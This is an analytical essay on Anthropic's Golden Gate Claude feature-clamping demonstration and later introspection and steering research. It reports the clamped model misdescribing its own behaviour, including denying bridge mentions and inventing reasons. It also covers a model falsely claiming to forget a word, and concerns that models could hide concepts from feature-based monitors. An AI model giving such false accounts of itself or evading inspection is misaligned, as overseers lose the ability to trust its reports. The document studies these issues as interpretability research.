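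A clamp changes none of the model's weights, whereas fine-tuning can change many of them. The researchers can make the clamp stronger or weaker by changing one number, and removing it restores the original model exactly. Training the SAE once also gives them millions of directions, while each new fine-tuned behaviour needs its own training run. The team also tried a way of finding directions that takes less compute, by comparing Sonnet's activations on a few texts with and without the concept. This worked in only two of seven cases, though the team had chosen all seven because clamping worked in them.

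Anthropic's phrase "a precise, surgical change" is a fair description of what the researchers did to the model, because they changed the amount of one known direction at one layer, and the formula gives the exact size of the change at every token.

The comparison to surgery describes the effects much less well. Surgery is supposed to leave healthy tissue alone, but the clamp operated on every word of every conversation, including those that had nothing to do with bridges. A system prompt can tell a model to mention the bridge only when somebody asks about travel, but the clamp had no such condition. A feature value high enough to change an answer about Sonnet's physical form was also high enough to interfere with other requests. When Willison asked the public version for a pretzel recipe, the response included a bridge.

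The high multiplier also spreads the change to neighbouring concepts. To use invented numbers, suppose that the features for the bridge and another San Francisco landmark each have an ordinary maximum of 5, and that their directions have a dot product of 0.3. At 10× the maximum, a shift of 50 along the bridge direction adds 50 × 0.3 = 15 to the landmark's measurement, which is three times its maximum. A shift of 5 would add only 1.5. An unrelated direction with a dot product of 0.01 would change by just 0.5 even at 10×. So although the researchers set only one feature, later layers may also have received strong signals for related concepts.

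Opus scored the feature's label only for activations up to the feature's observed maximum, so at 10× that maximum the only evidence for the label is what the model writes. In the bridge experiment, the answer was still clearly about the bridge, so the feature seems to have kept its meaning. But a description of a photograph of the bridge would also have been about the bridge, and nothing in the earlier measurements suggested that Sonnet would speak as the bridge instead.

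The experiment on hatred and slurs gives another reason for caution. With the feature clamped at 20×, Sonnet wrote racist text and then attacked itself for it, saying that it was "clearly biased" and should be "eliminated from the internet". The researchers found this unnerving and thought it suggested an internal conflict of sorts. The clamp had forced up one feature, but the rest of the model still responded to the resulting text, so the feature's label alone would not have predicted the final behaviour.

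Anthropic's announcement called the change precise and surgical but also warned that the model might behave in "unexpected—even jarring" ways. Templeton and colleagues did not measure how much the bridge clamp damaged Sonnet's performance on unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic or programming, so most of the evidence about its side effects comes from people who talked to the public version.

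## What users saw during the day of public access

People who clicked the bridge icon could type whatever they liked, and few set out to measure anything. They asked for pet names and recipes, or asked the model who it was. The public record consists mostly of replies that people thought were worth keeping. Two items are especially useful because they are fairly long and have a known author and date: the pretzel recipe that Willison posted on 24 May 2024, and a conversation with 15 replies from the model that riceissa saved the same day.

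### Answers bent towards the bridge

In the mildest cases, the model gave an acceptable answer to the user's request but worked the bridge into it. Anthropic gave two examples in its announcement. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the model suggested paying the bridge toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that can't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day.

Anthropic described these replies but didn't print them. It wrote that the model "will recommend" paying the toll, so the examples describe what the company expected readers to see rather than particular conversations.

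Willison asked for names for a pet pelican. The first suggestion was "Golden Gate", which the model said would suit the bird "with its striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables." The cables are presumably the bridge's, but the sentence attributes them to the pelican. Willison quoted only the first suggestion, so his post doesn't show whether the others also involved bridges.

The topic could also influence an answer that never mentioned the bridge. riceissa asked the model to avoid the bridge and San Francisco for ten replies, and a few lines later asked how it was doing. It replied that it had been a bit concerned about the low fog that morning, but that the day had turned sunny, and it mentioned the marine winds in the bay area. The request may have kept the names out of this answer but not the setting. The clamp's effect on neighbouring features could also have contributed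 to the mentions of the fog and the bay.

### The pretzel recipe

Willison also asked for "a really tasty recipe for chocolate covered pretzels". The reply has a title, seven numbered steps and a list of seven ingredients with quantities, which doesn't include pretzels. The first ingredient is a box of "Golden Gate Bridge baked bricks", or other bricks if those are unavailable. The others are flour, a gallon of seawater "for humid environment", sugar, milk chocolate chips, dark chocolate chips and optional peanuts.

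Most of the steps mix ordinary cooking with something about the bridge:

| Step | Ordinary cooking | The bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dissolve a tablespoon of salt in four cups of warm water | Let the fog roll in over the bridge |
| 2 | Mix two cups of flour with two cups of sugar | Moisten them with the salt-water fog |
| 3 | Flatten pieces of dough and leave them for 20 minutes to firm up | Lay a length of the bridge out flat and make the dough into bricks |
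| 4 | – | Cross above the bridge by hot air balloon or helicopter and come back, which helps to keep it orange |
| 5 | Melt eight ounces of chocolate chips over low heat | Melt them in "the seawater around you" |
| 6 | Pour the warm chocolate over and let it dry | Wipe away the fog, coat the bridge and the bricks, and leave the bridge open to pedestrians |
| 7 | Add peanuts for crunch | Enjoy a chocolate-covered Golden Gate Bridge |

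The middle column is close to a real method for making a snack coated in chocolate. The cook mixes a dough, shapes it, lets it rest, melts the chocolate, pours it over and waits for it to dry. The flour and sugar in step 2 match the amounts in the ingredient list, and the peanuts are optional both at the top and at the end. So the clamped model could still follow the format of a recipe and keep track of some details over a page of text.

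The model's pretzel recipe does not stay on its subject. The word "pretzel" appears only in the opening line and the title. Where the recipe should name what the cook shapes and coats, it has bricks or the bridge instead. Step 4 involves no cooking and is only about looking after the bridge and the view.

The recipe's title suggests that the model understood the request but strayed from it while writing. Once the bricks were in the ingredient list, the model had an ordinary reason to use them in later steps, in addition to the clamp's constant influence. One early substitution could therefore spoil the rest of the recipe. Nobody tested this on the recipe, for instance by deleting the bricks and letting the model continue.

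The recipe also has more ordinary mistakes. It lists 32 ounces of chocolate but uses eight, uses salt that isn't on the ingredient list, and omits the baking step. An ordinary chatbot can make mistakes like these, so the clamp may not have caused them.

Turning up the feature made the Golden Gate Bridge a much more likely topic, but it didn't give Sonnet any new facts about the bridge, and the model still made mistakes about it. The bridge is a steel suspension bridge, and the model invented the baked bricks it mentioned. In the conversation with riceissa, it placed itself on the Pacific coastline with the bridge to the west, where there is only ocean.

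Another user, Jskf, complained of a different kind of breakdown in an X post included in Zvi Mowshowitz's round-up of the paper and the demonstration, *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* (LessWrong, 27 May 2024). Jskf thought that the clamp "breaks the model too much", because the model was misreading questions as well as steering towards the bridge, and wished that Anthropic had given users a slider for the clamped value. The public version had only one setting, so the recipe shows that the clamp could ruin a simple task, but not whether a weaker clamp could have brought up the bridge without ruining it.

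### Whether the public model claimed to be the bridge

When researchers had asked Sonnet about its physical form in the laboratory, it said it was the bridge. Anthropic told visitors that the public version would "likely" give a similar answer if they asked what it imagined it looked like, and Mowshowitz used the claim as the title of his round-up. A reader could easily get the impression that the public model always believed it was a bridge.

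In the conversation that riceissa saved, the model instead answered "who are you?" by saying that it was Claude, an artificial intelligence created by Anthropic. It added that it was "particularly fascinated" by the Golden Gate Bridge, but had no physical form and lived "in the cloud as computer code". When riceissa repeated the question later, the model again said that it was Claude, created by Anthropic, and that it had no physical form, though it claimed that its software and sensors could recreate San Francisco's landmarks.

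These answers are close to Sonnet's unclamped answers to questions about its physical form, though riceissa hadn't asked about that.

In other replies the model wrote as if it had a body and was near the bridge, but it never plainly claimed to be the bridge in any of the 15 replies. It opened the conversation by welcoming riceissa to the bridge like a tour guide and pointing out the people walking, running and biking. Later it described salty mist and passing cargo ships, with the bridge as part of the view. It came closest to speaking as the bridge in its last reply, when it wrote, "I make up for it with gorgeous views." That line could perhaps be the bridge speaking, but in the same reply the model called the bridge "her" and promised never to tire of admiring her.

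The difference may have several causes, but the wording of the questions seems the most likely. Sonnet had been trained to answer "Who are you?" with its name. "What is your physical form?" calls for an object, which Sonnet normally doesn't have, and the clamp made one particular object extremely prominent. The question in Anthropic's announcement, about what the model imagines it looks like, also calls for something physical. But riceissa didn't try either of those questions, and Anthropic didn't publish the clamped model's answer to "Who are you?", so the comparison is between different questions in different settings.

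The position of the question in the conversation might also matter. Before riceissa first asked it, the model had already written a greeting in the voice of a guide, and it may have stayed in a similar role. The model called itself Claude both times it was asked, but this is weak evidence about the effect of position, because the second time it could read its first answer and repeat it. A better test would have been to ask the question in many new conversations and at different points in longer ones.

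Chance also plays a part. A chatbot usually chooses each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that the public model claimed to be the bridge in one out of three answers to "who are you?". If the two answers were independent, the chance of seeing no such claim in either would be

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 \approx 0.44$$

If the model claimed to be the bridge nine times out of ten, the chance of getting two answers without that claim would be only 0.01. But the model could read its first answer when it wrote the second, so it is safer to count the two as little more than one, which raises the chance to as much as 0.1. The conversation is therefore some evidence against the public model nearly always claiming to be the bridge when users asked who it was, but it doesn't show whether the model did so fairly often or never.

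The public clamp may have been weaker than the laboratory one, which might have left more of Sonnet's usual self-description in place. The public site may also have begun each conversation with a system prompt naming the model as Claude, which the laboratory setup may not have done.

Users did repeat a request, though not one about the model's identity. In the Pantsbuild thread, a user tried a conversation about somebody named Josh three times and was surprised by how much the replies changed. The account is anonymous and undated, but it is consistent with random sampling. It doesn't help distinguish between the other explanations, and no user seems to have published a comparison that would.

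### How far the saved replies can be trusted

The public demonstration fixed one weakness of the laboratory evidence, which was that Anthropic's researchers had chosen the prompts. For a day, outsiders could try any prompt they wanted on a version of a commercial model. Users chose the pelican and pretzel prompts themselves, and the bridge appeared in both responses. If the effect had depended on a few chosen questions, users would have found out quickly.

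But users then chose which replies to share. They picked funny or strange ones, so a dull answer that mentioned the bridge in passing was unlikely to reach anyone else. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the public model produced 10,000 answers about itself. If 2 per cent of them identified it as the bridge, there would be 200 such answers, enough to fill a social media feed. If 60 per cent did, there would be 6,000. Someone who saw only the best 20 screenshots could not tell these two cases apart.

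Descriptions of how often the bridge came up vary. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it came up in response to "most queries". *Links for May 2024* (2024), a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a model that tried to fit the bridge into every answer. Alexander warns at the top that he hasn't independently checked each link, and that readers usually find two or three items in such a post to be wrong or misleading.

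The conversation from riceissa includes the ordinary replies as well as the funny ones, so it allows a rough count. Of the 15 replies, all but one about the weather mention the bridge, eight of them by its full name. However, eight of riceissa's 14 messages named the bridge or San Francisco, and any chatbot might mention the bridge after that. The other messages got six replies, and five of those mention it. But five of these six replies came after riceissa had already brought up the subject, so the earlier talk may have influenced them. The count supports the claim that most replies mentioned the bridge better than the claim that every reply did, but it covers only one conversation by one person.

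The wording of the replies is harder to explain by users choosing which screenshots to share. The word "iconic" appears in 11 of the 15 replies to riceissa, in both of the replies that Willison posted and in the laboratory answer about the model's physical form. Fog appears in the pretzel recipe, the conversation with riceissa and Anthropic's example of a love story. People don't usually share a screenshot because it contains the word "iconic", so the repetition is more likely to reflect how the clamped model wrote, using people's stock phrases about the bridge wherever it mentioned the bridge.

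Nobody provided a proper control. Willison didn't post what ordinary Sonnet suggested for the pelican or the pretzels. This hardly matters for the bricks, because readers can tell that recipe is unusual without seeing a second one, but it matters much more for smaller faults, such as a misunderstood question or a forgotten ingredient.

The Pantsbuild thread may contain an accidental control. The user who wrote about Josh had at first overlooked the bridge icon, so the first of the three replies probably came from the ordinary model. That reply didn't mention the bridge, but it showed no understanding that the user was offering to pass on a message. The second reply showed the same misunderstanding and then quickly changed the subject to the Golden Gate. If the first reply did come from ordinary Claude, the clamp caused only the change of subject. Without that first reply, a reader would naturally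 have blamed the clamp for the misunderstanding too.

Another user in the Pantsbuild thread arrived after the icon had disappeared but still asked Claude about "Golden Gate Claude". Claude replied that the Golden Gate is a famous strait and bridge in California. The answer apparently came from ordinary Claude responding to words in the question, but in a cropped screenshot it could have passed for the altered model's output.

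Cropping makes it especially hard to judge replies in which the model claimed to be the bridge, because a screenshot of a single reply doesn't show whether the user had earlier told the model to play a part. A chatbot with no clamp will also pretend to be a bridge if asked. Text copied into a blog or a code-sharing site is also easy to edit. There is no sign that Willison or riceissa changed anything, and the similar vocabulary in their replies makes it less likely, but only Anthropic could have checked them against the original conversations. Anthropic published no logs of the day and no figures for how often the model mentioned the bridge or claimed to be it.

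## How the model described its own fixation

Most of the questions in the conversation that riceissa saved on 24 May 2024 are about the model's own behaviour. Over 15 replies, the model went from denying that it was obsessed with the bridge to announcing that it couldn't resist it. The public version had only one setting, so the clamp presumably stayed equally strong while the text of the conversation and the model's account of itself changed.

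### From denial to surrender

The model mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in the second sentence of its greeting, and in its next reply it described itself as particularly fascinated by the bridge. But when the user asked why it was obsessed, it replied that it wasn't, that an AI has no fixations, and that its role was to tell people about notable landmarks like this one.

The user then asked why it kept mentioning the bridge. "You're absolutely right, I don't actually keep mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge," the model replied, though the user had said the opposite. It claimed that its greeting hadn't mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge and had only described views of "the iconic bridge". It added that when the user asked who it was, it had "decided to be whimsical" and pretend to be in San Francisco. In fact it had answered that question by saying that it lived in the cloud, and it had posed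 as somebody in San Francisco only in the greeting.

Next the user proposed a game in which the model must not mention San Francisco or the bridge for ten replies. The model named San Francisco while accepting. An ordinary chatbot might have done that too, because it is hard to discuss a ban without naming what is banned. Only one reply in the game, about fog and the bay area, kept to the letter of the rule. When the user asked again who it was, the model brought up San Francisco's landmarks, and the user declared the round lost. The model wrote "Oops," and admitted that it couldn't resist. In the same sentence it promised to stop avoiding the subject and to be "more obedient".

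In the second round, the user asked where the model was. It said that it couldn't answer without discussing the bridge, then offered a bright orange colour and churning fog as hints that it was nowhere near San Francisco. When the user asked why it had mentioned the city, it denied having done so in that round, although it just had. When the user told it that it had lost again, it conceded that avoiding the bridge was "harder than I expected". In the third round, it answered the same question by mentioning the bridge by its full name. Its last reply began with a stage direction for a hearty laugh and concluded that since it couldn't avoid the bridge, it might as well embrace it.

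The model's denials and admissions matched the form of the user's messages. It denied the behavior all three times the user asked why it was doing something, and agreed all three times the user stated that the model had lost or had mentioned the bridge or the city. Six messages are too few to establish a rule, but if the answers had been based on a steady internal signal, they should have depended less on the wording.

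In this conversation the model never pointed out a lapse before the user did. Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*, a news article, describes a case where it did, but doesn't name the user or give a date. The user asked for an apple pie recipe that left the bridge out. The model managed a few steps, then wrote that the iconic orange bridge would come into view after 30 minutes of baking. It started a new paragraph with "Whoops, let me start over" and said it had no valid way to picture making an apple pie without the bridge.

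### Three accounts of the same remark

A remark like "Whoops" could arise in at least three ways. The most ordinary is that the model reads its own text and can detect an irrelevant mention of the bridge in its recipe as easily as in someone else's.

The model could also be confabulating, which means giving a fluent but false explanation of its own behaviour. People do this when they give a sensible reason for a choice without noticing what else influenced it. The claim about whimsy is the clearest example in the transcript. The bridge kept coming up because Anthropic had clamped a feature, not because the model had decided to mention it. The model can easily be both reading its earlier text and confabulating. It can learn from that text that it mentioned the bridge, but not why, so it may well make up a reason if the user asks for one.

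The third possibility is that the model detects the altered state itself. A layer after the clamp might register that a strong bridge signal doesn't belong in a conversation about pie, and this might influence the answer.

The transcript doesn't distinguish the first account from the third. The model had named the bridge before the user asked about it, so both accounts predict that it could comment on its habit. Its final statement that it cannot resist the bridge is roughly true, since the clamp was keeping the feature active, but after three lost rounds anyone who had read the conversation could have said the same. The "Whoops" in the apple pie recipe is also ambiguous, because the orange bridge was already in the text.

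To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to ask the model, before it mentions the bridge, whether anything is unusual, and count only answers that report something unusual before naming the bridge. The experimenter would also have to ask the same question with the clamp off, in case the model answers yes anyway.

### Asking before the model has named the concept

According to Transformer, remarks like the one in the apple pie recipe led Jack Lindsey, who had worked on the 2024 paper, to wonder whether a model that can recognise its own strange output could also detect what was causing it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports his experiments, which Anthropic published in October 2025.

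Lindsey requires four things before he counts a self-description as introspective awareness:

- It must be accurate.
- It must depend on the internal state, so that a different state would have produced a different description.
- The influence must be internal, so the model can't have worked the answer out from its own earlier text.
- The model must represent the fact that it has this state, and not just blurt out the concept.

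He illustrates the third requirement with an example that could describe Golden Gate Claude, in which a model steered to obsess about a concept may recognise the obsession after a few sentences. He does not count that as introspection. He also concedes that his experiments give only indirect evidence on the fourth requirement.

To obtain a direction for a word, he recorded the model's activations just before it answered the prompt "Tell me about" followed by that word, then subtracted the average for other words. He added a multiple of the result to the residual stream:

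$$\mathbf{v}_w = \mathbf{a}_w - \bar{\mathbf{a}} \qquad\qquad \mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{x} + s\,\mathbf{v}_w$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_w$ is the recording for word *w*, $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ is the average and *s* is the injection strength. The injection adds a fixed amount and needs no SAE, unlike the bridge clamp.

In the prompt, researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so in half the trials. They then asked whether it detected a thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection began just before the question and continued throughout the answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the word for the injected concept, and identified that concept correctly.

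Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials over 50 random words, at the layer and strength that worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3 per cent would have only about a 5 per cent chance of producing no false alarms in 100 trials (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the true rate is probably below 3 per cent, well under the 20 per cent success rate.

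The model's initial "yes" is more surprising than its naming of the concept, because an injected "bread" direction naturally makes it more likely to write "bread". Lindsey tested whether injections simply make a model more agreeable by asking unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no", and the injections didn't produce more "yes" answers. The model might also claim to detect a thought because that gives it an opening to talk about bread, so he changed the prompt to let a model that detected nothing talk about any concept it liked. Opus 4.1 still detected injections in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

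Anthropic's summary, *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), compares these results with the public demonstration. According to the summary, Golden Gate Claude did not seem aware of its obsession until it had seen itself mention the bridge repeatedly, while Opus 4.1 could recognise an injection before naming the concept. The transcript fits this description of Golden Gate Claude, except that even repeated mentions may not have made the model aware. It had already mentioned the bridge in three replies when it denied that it kept mentioning it.

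The demonstration was also a poor test of whether Claude 3 Sonnet could detect the clamp. Nobody is known to have opened a conversation by explaining the injection and asking about it, and the explanation makes a large difference. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without that explanation, only 2 of 50 answers under injection suggested introspective awareness. Claude 3 Sonnet was among the nine production models he tested, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Some of the older models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises.

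The strength of the public clamp probably made detection harder too. Opus 4.1 didn't notice injections that were too weak, and the injected concept dominated its responses when an injection was too strong. With "vegetables" it lost track of who it was and wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it, and with "dust" it reported a tiny speck as if it could see one. Golden Gate Claude, which brought the bridge into most of its answers and sometimes claimed to be the bridge, looks more like these cases than like the successful detections. Clamp strength and injection strength aren't measured on comparable scales, though, so this inference rests only on the resemblance.

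One failure closely resembles the apple pie recipe. After an injection of "amphitheaters" at a late layer, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote that its mental state felt like its "typical amphitheaters", broke off to say that this was odd, and then correctly reported an injected thought. Lindsey didn't count this as a success because the model wrote the word before it reported the thought.

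### Claims about feelings

The experiment tests only whether the model detects an injection and names the concept. Opus 4.1 added other descriptions, such as calling a thought "overly intense", and sometimes claimed an emotional response. Lindsey warns that the model may have made these details up, since the prompt invites them and he has no way to check them. Golden Gate Claude's fascination, its hearty laugh and its promise never to tire of admiring the bridge are claims of the same sort, but no successful detection supports them.

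A model could correctly report that a concept is present in its activations whether or not it feels anything. Anthropic distinguishes phenomenal consciousness (raw subjective experience) from access consciousness (information available for reasoning and report). It says its results don't directly address the first and might suggest a rudimentary form of the second, though even that is unclear. Axios' *Anthropic says its Claude models show signs of introspection* (2025) reports that Lindsey avoids the term "self-awareness". The company was still making this distinction in July 2026, when it told Claude to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying an unrelated sentence. According to Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026), the company's paper on that work used the word "conscious" more than 200 times without claiming that its models were conscious.

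### The follow-up on open models

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the injection test on models whose weights are public. It isn't fully independent, because some of the researchers work at Anthropic or were in its fellowship programme, but outsiders can rerun the experiments. The main model was Google's Gemma 3 27B, and the team injected 500 concepts. These are the shares of trials in which it claimed to detect a thought:

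| Version of Gemma 3 27B | With an injection | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 40% | 42.3% |
| After post-training | 10.8% | 0% |
| After post-training, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The base model answered "yes" about as often whether or not there was anything to detect. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning, made the answers informative. In a second model, OLMo 3.1 32B, training to imitate good answers did not produce the ability, which appeared only once training used pairs of better and worse answers.

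The last row is relevant to Golden Gate Claude's denials. The team removed the direction associated with refusing requests from the model's activations, because post-training may also teach assistants to deny having thoughts or internal states. Detection rose about sixfold, but with some false alarms. So when the clamped Sonnet wrote that as an artificial intelligence it had no obsession, it may have been repeating a trained disclaimer. The denial is therefore poor evidence that nothing in the network had registered the clamp, though it isn't evidence that anything had.

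The researchers also traced part of the mechanism. A group of "gate" features promotes the answer "no" by default. An injection activates features in earlier layers that suppress the gates, allowing a "yes". Naming the concept depends on largely separate machinery in later layers, so a model could detect a disturbance but misidentify its content. Lindsey suspects this happened when he injected random directions into Opus 4.1. At high strength, the model reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials, but the words it named had no discernible pattern.

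These results show that the third account is possible in principle for some models under favourable conditions, but not that it explains anything Golden Gate Claude wrote. Lindsey thinks the mechanisms could be shallow and narrow, and notes that he used few prompts and a kind of interference that models never encounter in training.

### Invented intentions and forbidden thoughts

Another of Lindsey's experiments may help to explain the claim about whimsy. He showed Opus 4.1 a sentence about a crooked painting, asked what word came to mind, and inserted "bread" as the model's answer. He then asked whether the model had meant to say that. It normally apologised and called the word an accident. But if he had injected the "bread" direction while the model was processing the sentence, it tended to accept the word as its own. In one case it justified the word by making up a short story in which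 "bread" came after a line about a crooked painting.

Two controls show that the model was relying on its earlier activations. Injecting a different word did not have the same effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the inserted answer. The model seems to compare its answer with the one its earlier activations were leading to.

In Golden Gate Claude, the bridge signal was present at every token, including those before each mention of the bridge. If Claude 3 Sonnet similarly compared what it had said with its apparent intentions, it would have found that they matched, and it would naturally have reported deciding to mention the bridge. The clamp would then have caused both the behaviour and the false evidence that it was deliberate. This is speculative, since the effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in other models.

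The game's ban on the bridge may have slightly strengthened the signal that the model needed to suppress, on top of the clamp. Lindsey found a similar effect when he asked models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, or while not thinking about it. The word's direction was weaker when models were told not to think about the word, but it was usually still above its normal level because the instruction mentions the word. In Opus 4.1 it faded by the final layer, so it could no longer affect the output. In all the Claude 3 models it was still raised at that layer, which Lindsey compares to a motor impulse.

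### Correcting course while the steering continues

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied models that break off and start again, as Golden Gate Claude did with the apple pie. They gave five open models 38 requests to explain something and boosted an unrelated SAE feature on every token of the answer. A judge model looked for explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt out of 100. The researchers adjusted the boost so that first attempts averaged about 30.

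Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of its answers, and in 3.8 per cent of all answers its last attempt was better than its first. The four smaller models improved on their first attempt in less than 1 per cent of answers. There were no restarts in 7,892 trials without steering, so the steering was causing them. In one example, Llama began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, said it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly sensible explanation with a stray reference to optics.

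McKenzie and colleagues found that off-topic text alone can trigger a restart like this, even when the model has no altered state to detect. They took the openings of such answers, including the off-topic text, and gave them to the same model without steering, as if it had written them. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the steered model. About 95 per cent of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's. The text could easily have triggered the "Whoops" in the apple pie recipe too.

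It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. The researchers scored text that Llama wrote under steering. It scored 8.7 with nothing on-topic before it, 30.4 after an on-topic passage from the unsteered model, and 54.5 after a natural self-correction. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the particular wording of the correction, or from some internal mechanism that resists the steering.

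Instructing Llama to stop and get back on track after any drift raised its restart rate from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent. The user who wanted a pie without a bridge had given a similar instruction, which may have made the "Whoops" more likely. But producing the words of a correction is easier than correcting the answer. When McKenzie and colleagues trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction, it restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer did not rise. Golden Gate Claude also apologised readily, but in the game it went straight back to the bridge.

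Sonnet condemned its own racist text when Templeton and colleagues clamped the hatred feature, which raises the same question. In *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, Mowshowitz wrote that he hadn't instinctively predicted this, but that it made sense given Sonnet's fine-tuning. A model trained to reject slurs condemns the one it has just written, and the clamp then produces the next. Sonnet could do this without detecting the clamp. One could check by giving unclamped Sonnet the racist passage as its own unfinished answer. If it condemned the passage just as readily, the text alone would explain the self-criticism.

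## How researchers, commentators and the press read it

Anthropic published its paper on 21 May 2024 and opened the altered model to the public two days later. Journalists and researchers wrote mostly about the paper, several on the day it came out, so their descriptions of Claude claiming to be a bridge refer to the laboratory experiment. Reactions to the public model came mainly from people who had talked to it, and few were interested in what it proved.

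### Anthropic's claims about understanding and safety

Anthropic saw the public model as a sign that it was beginning to understand how language models work, and as a step towards adjusting safety-related features. Its staff had already made similar claims about the paper. *No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work* (Perrigo, 2024), an article for TIME, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thought the team's interventions on Claude suggested progress towards an X-ray or MRI scan of an AI model. He wanted to look inside a model directly, "like scanning the brain instead of interviewing someone."

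When the researchers read feature activations, they were doing something like a brain scan, which records activity without changing it. Clamping a feature is closer to stimulating part of the brain with an electrode and watching what the patient does. People who used Golden Gate Claude saw the effects of the clamp but not the activation readings.

Chris Olah, who led the interpretability team, expressed his hopes as questions in posts that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*. He asked whether monitoring or steering features could make a model safer once it is in use, whether features could serve as a "test set" for safety that shows how well efforts to align a model are working, and whether they could contribute to an "affirmative safety case", an evidence-based argument that a system is safe. He told Perrigo that really understanding these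 systems might let researchers say whether a model is safe or only appears safe, but that this would take a lot of progress.

The bridge demonstration is direct evidence that steering can change the behaviour of a commercial model, but it doesn't test the feature's sensitivity, which monitoring depends on. A safety case would also need some assurance that the SAE hadn't missed a dangerous feature, and the researchers had none. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) quotes their admission that they had no estimate of how many features Sonnet contains, and reports that finding them all might take more computing power than training the model did.

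The paper came closest to a safety application in a small experiment on honesty. The researchers asked Sonnet to forget a word, and it claimed it had, though its architecture makes that impossible. When they clamped a feature for internal conflict to twice its maximum, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. Mowshowitz at first found it strange to call the original answer deceptive, since the model was going along with a harmless request, but the researcher known as Davidad persuaded him that it was still dishonest. Mowshowitz also saw "splash damage" in the result, with one concept affecting another. If so, a safety team couldn't rely on a feature's label to predict what clamping it would do.

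Mowshowitz raised a further worry about using features for safety. If companies start to train models on the results of inspecting their features, the models might end up with dangerous concepts in places where the inspection doesn't find them. The bridge feature is weak evidence about that situation, because Sonnet's training took no account of what an observer would find inside it and so didn't reward hiding concepts.

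### Press coverage

Some reports gave the bridge much more prominence than others. Perrigo mentioned it only in a quotation about why single neurons are hard to interpret. His main example was the unsafe code feature, which made Claude write code with a security flaw when the researchers turned it up. He also reported their caution that more study was needed to establish whether such features would reliably make a model safer.

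VentureBeat's *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge* called the bridge the "most amusing example" and likened the technique to mind control. The article describes the 10× experiment accurately, but "tricked" is the wrong word. A trick depends on false information, whereas the researchers asked Claude an ordinary question and changed its activations. VentureBeat also contrasted the millions of features found with "billions" in the largest models, although the researchers had given no total.

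Axios published its article on 24 May, when the public model was probably still online or had just gone offline, but covered only the paper. It cautioned that each model might need its own costly catalogue of features, and that malicious users could adjust the same features to make a model more harmful. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI interpretability research shines a light into the black box* used the more modest image of a candle, and quoted Anthropic's statement that its features were a small subset of the concepts Claude had learned.

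Gizmodo warned that Anthropic, like any for-profit company, might have business reasons for presenting its research as it did, but pointed out that the paper was public and readers could judge the methods for themselves. That is only partly reassuring, because outsiders had no access to Sonnet's weights and couldn't repeat the experiments.

Kevin Roose covered the paper in The New York Times on the day of its release. According to Mowshowitz, Roose called it actual good news that could help to solve the black-box problem and make models easier to control. Mowshowitz found the coverage reasonably accurate but worried that it made the work look like "a bigger deal and more progress than it was." A commenter on a critical post about the paper quotes Olah as saying in Roose's article that many challenges remained, "but the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock." A hurried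 reader could easily overlook the remaining challenges and conclude that the hard part was over.

Roose was obviously joking when he wrote of the public model, "We can stop making LLMs now, this is the best one," in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces. The remark shouldn't count as part of his assessment of the research.

Josh Batson, one of the Anthropic researchers behind the paper, was a guest on Roose's podcast, Hard Fork, on 31 May. The summary of the episode, *Google Eats Rocks + A Win for A.I. Interpretability* (2024), describes Batson explaining how the experiment that made Claude obsessed with the bridge "represents a major breakthrough" in understanding language models. The phrase is the programme's, and it is stronger than Anthropic's own claim to be beginning to understand them. The summary also credits the breakthrough to the bridge experiment, although most of the scientific work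 had gone into finding the features.

### Casper's ten predictions

The most detailed criticism came from Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher. On 5 May, before the paper came out, he had published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would contain. Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, compared them with the paper on the day of its release:

| Predicted content | Probability | In the paper? |
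|---|---|---|
| People inspect the texts that activate features | 99% | Yes |
| Researchers turn hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked example of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning through the SAE that beats existing methods | 20% | No |
| An SAE that removes abilities absent from its training data | 20% | No |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour found in the SAE's training data | 25% | No |
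| The same for a new fault absent from that data | 5% | No |
| Spotting unusual inputs by their reconstruction error | 15% | No |
| Safety training that disturbs the features | 10% | No |
| Edits that researchers did not choose by looking at features | 5% | No |

The three outcomes that Casper considered likely all happened, and none of the others did. For the sixth, he required a fix that could compete with other methods. The bridge experiment belongs in the second row. Casper called such experiments "streetlight edits", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

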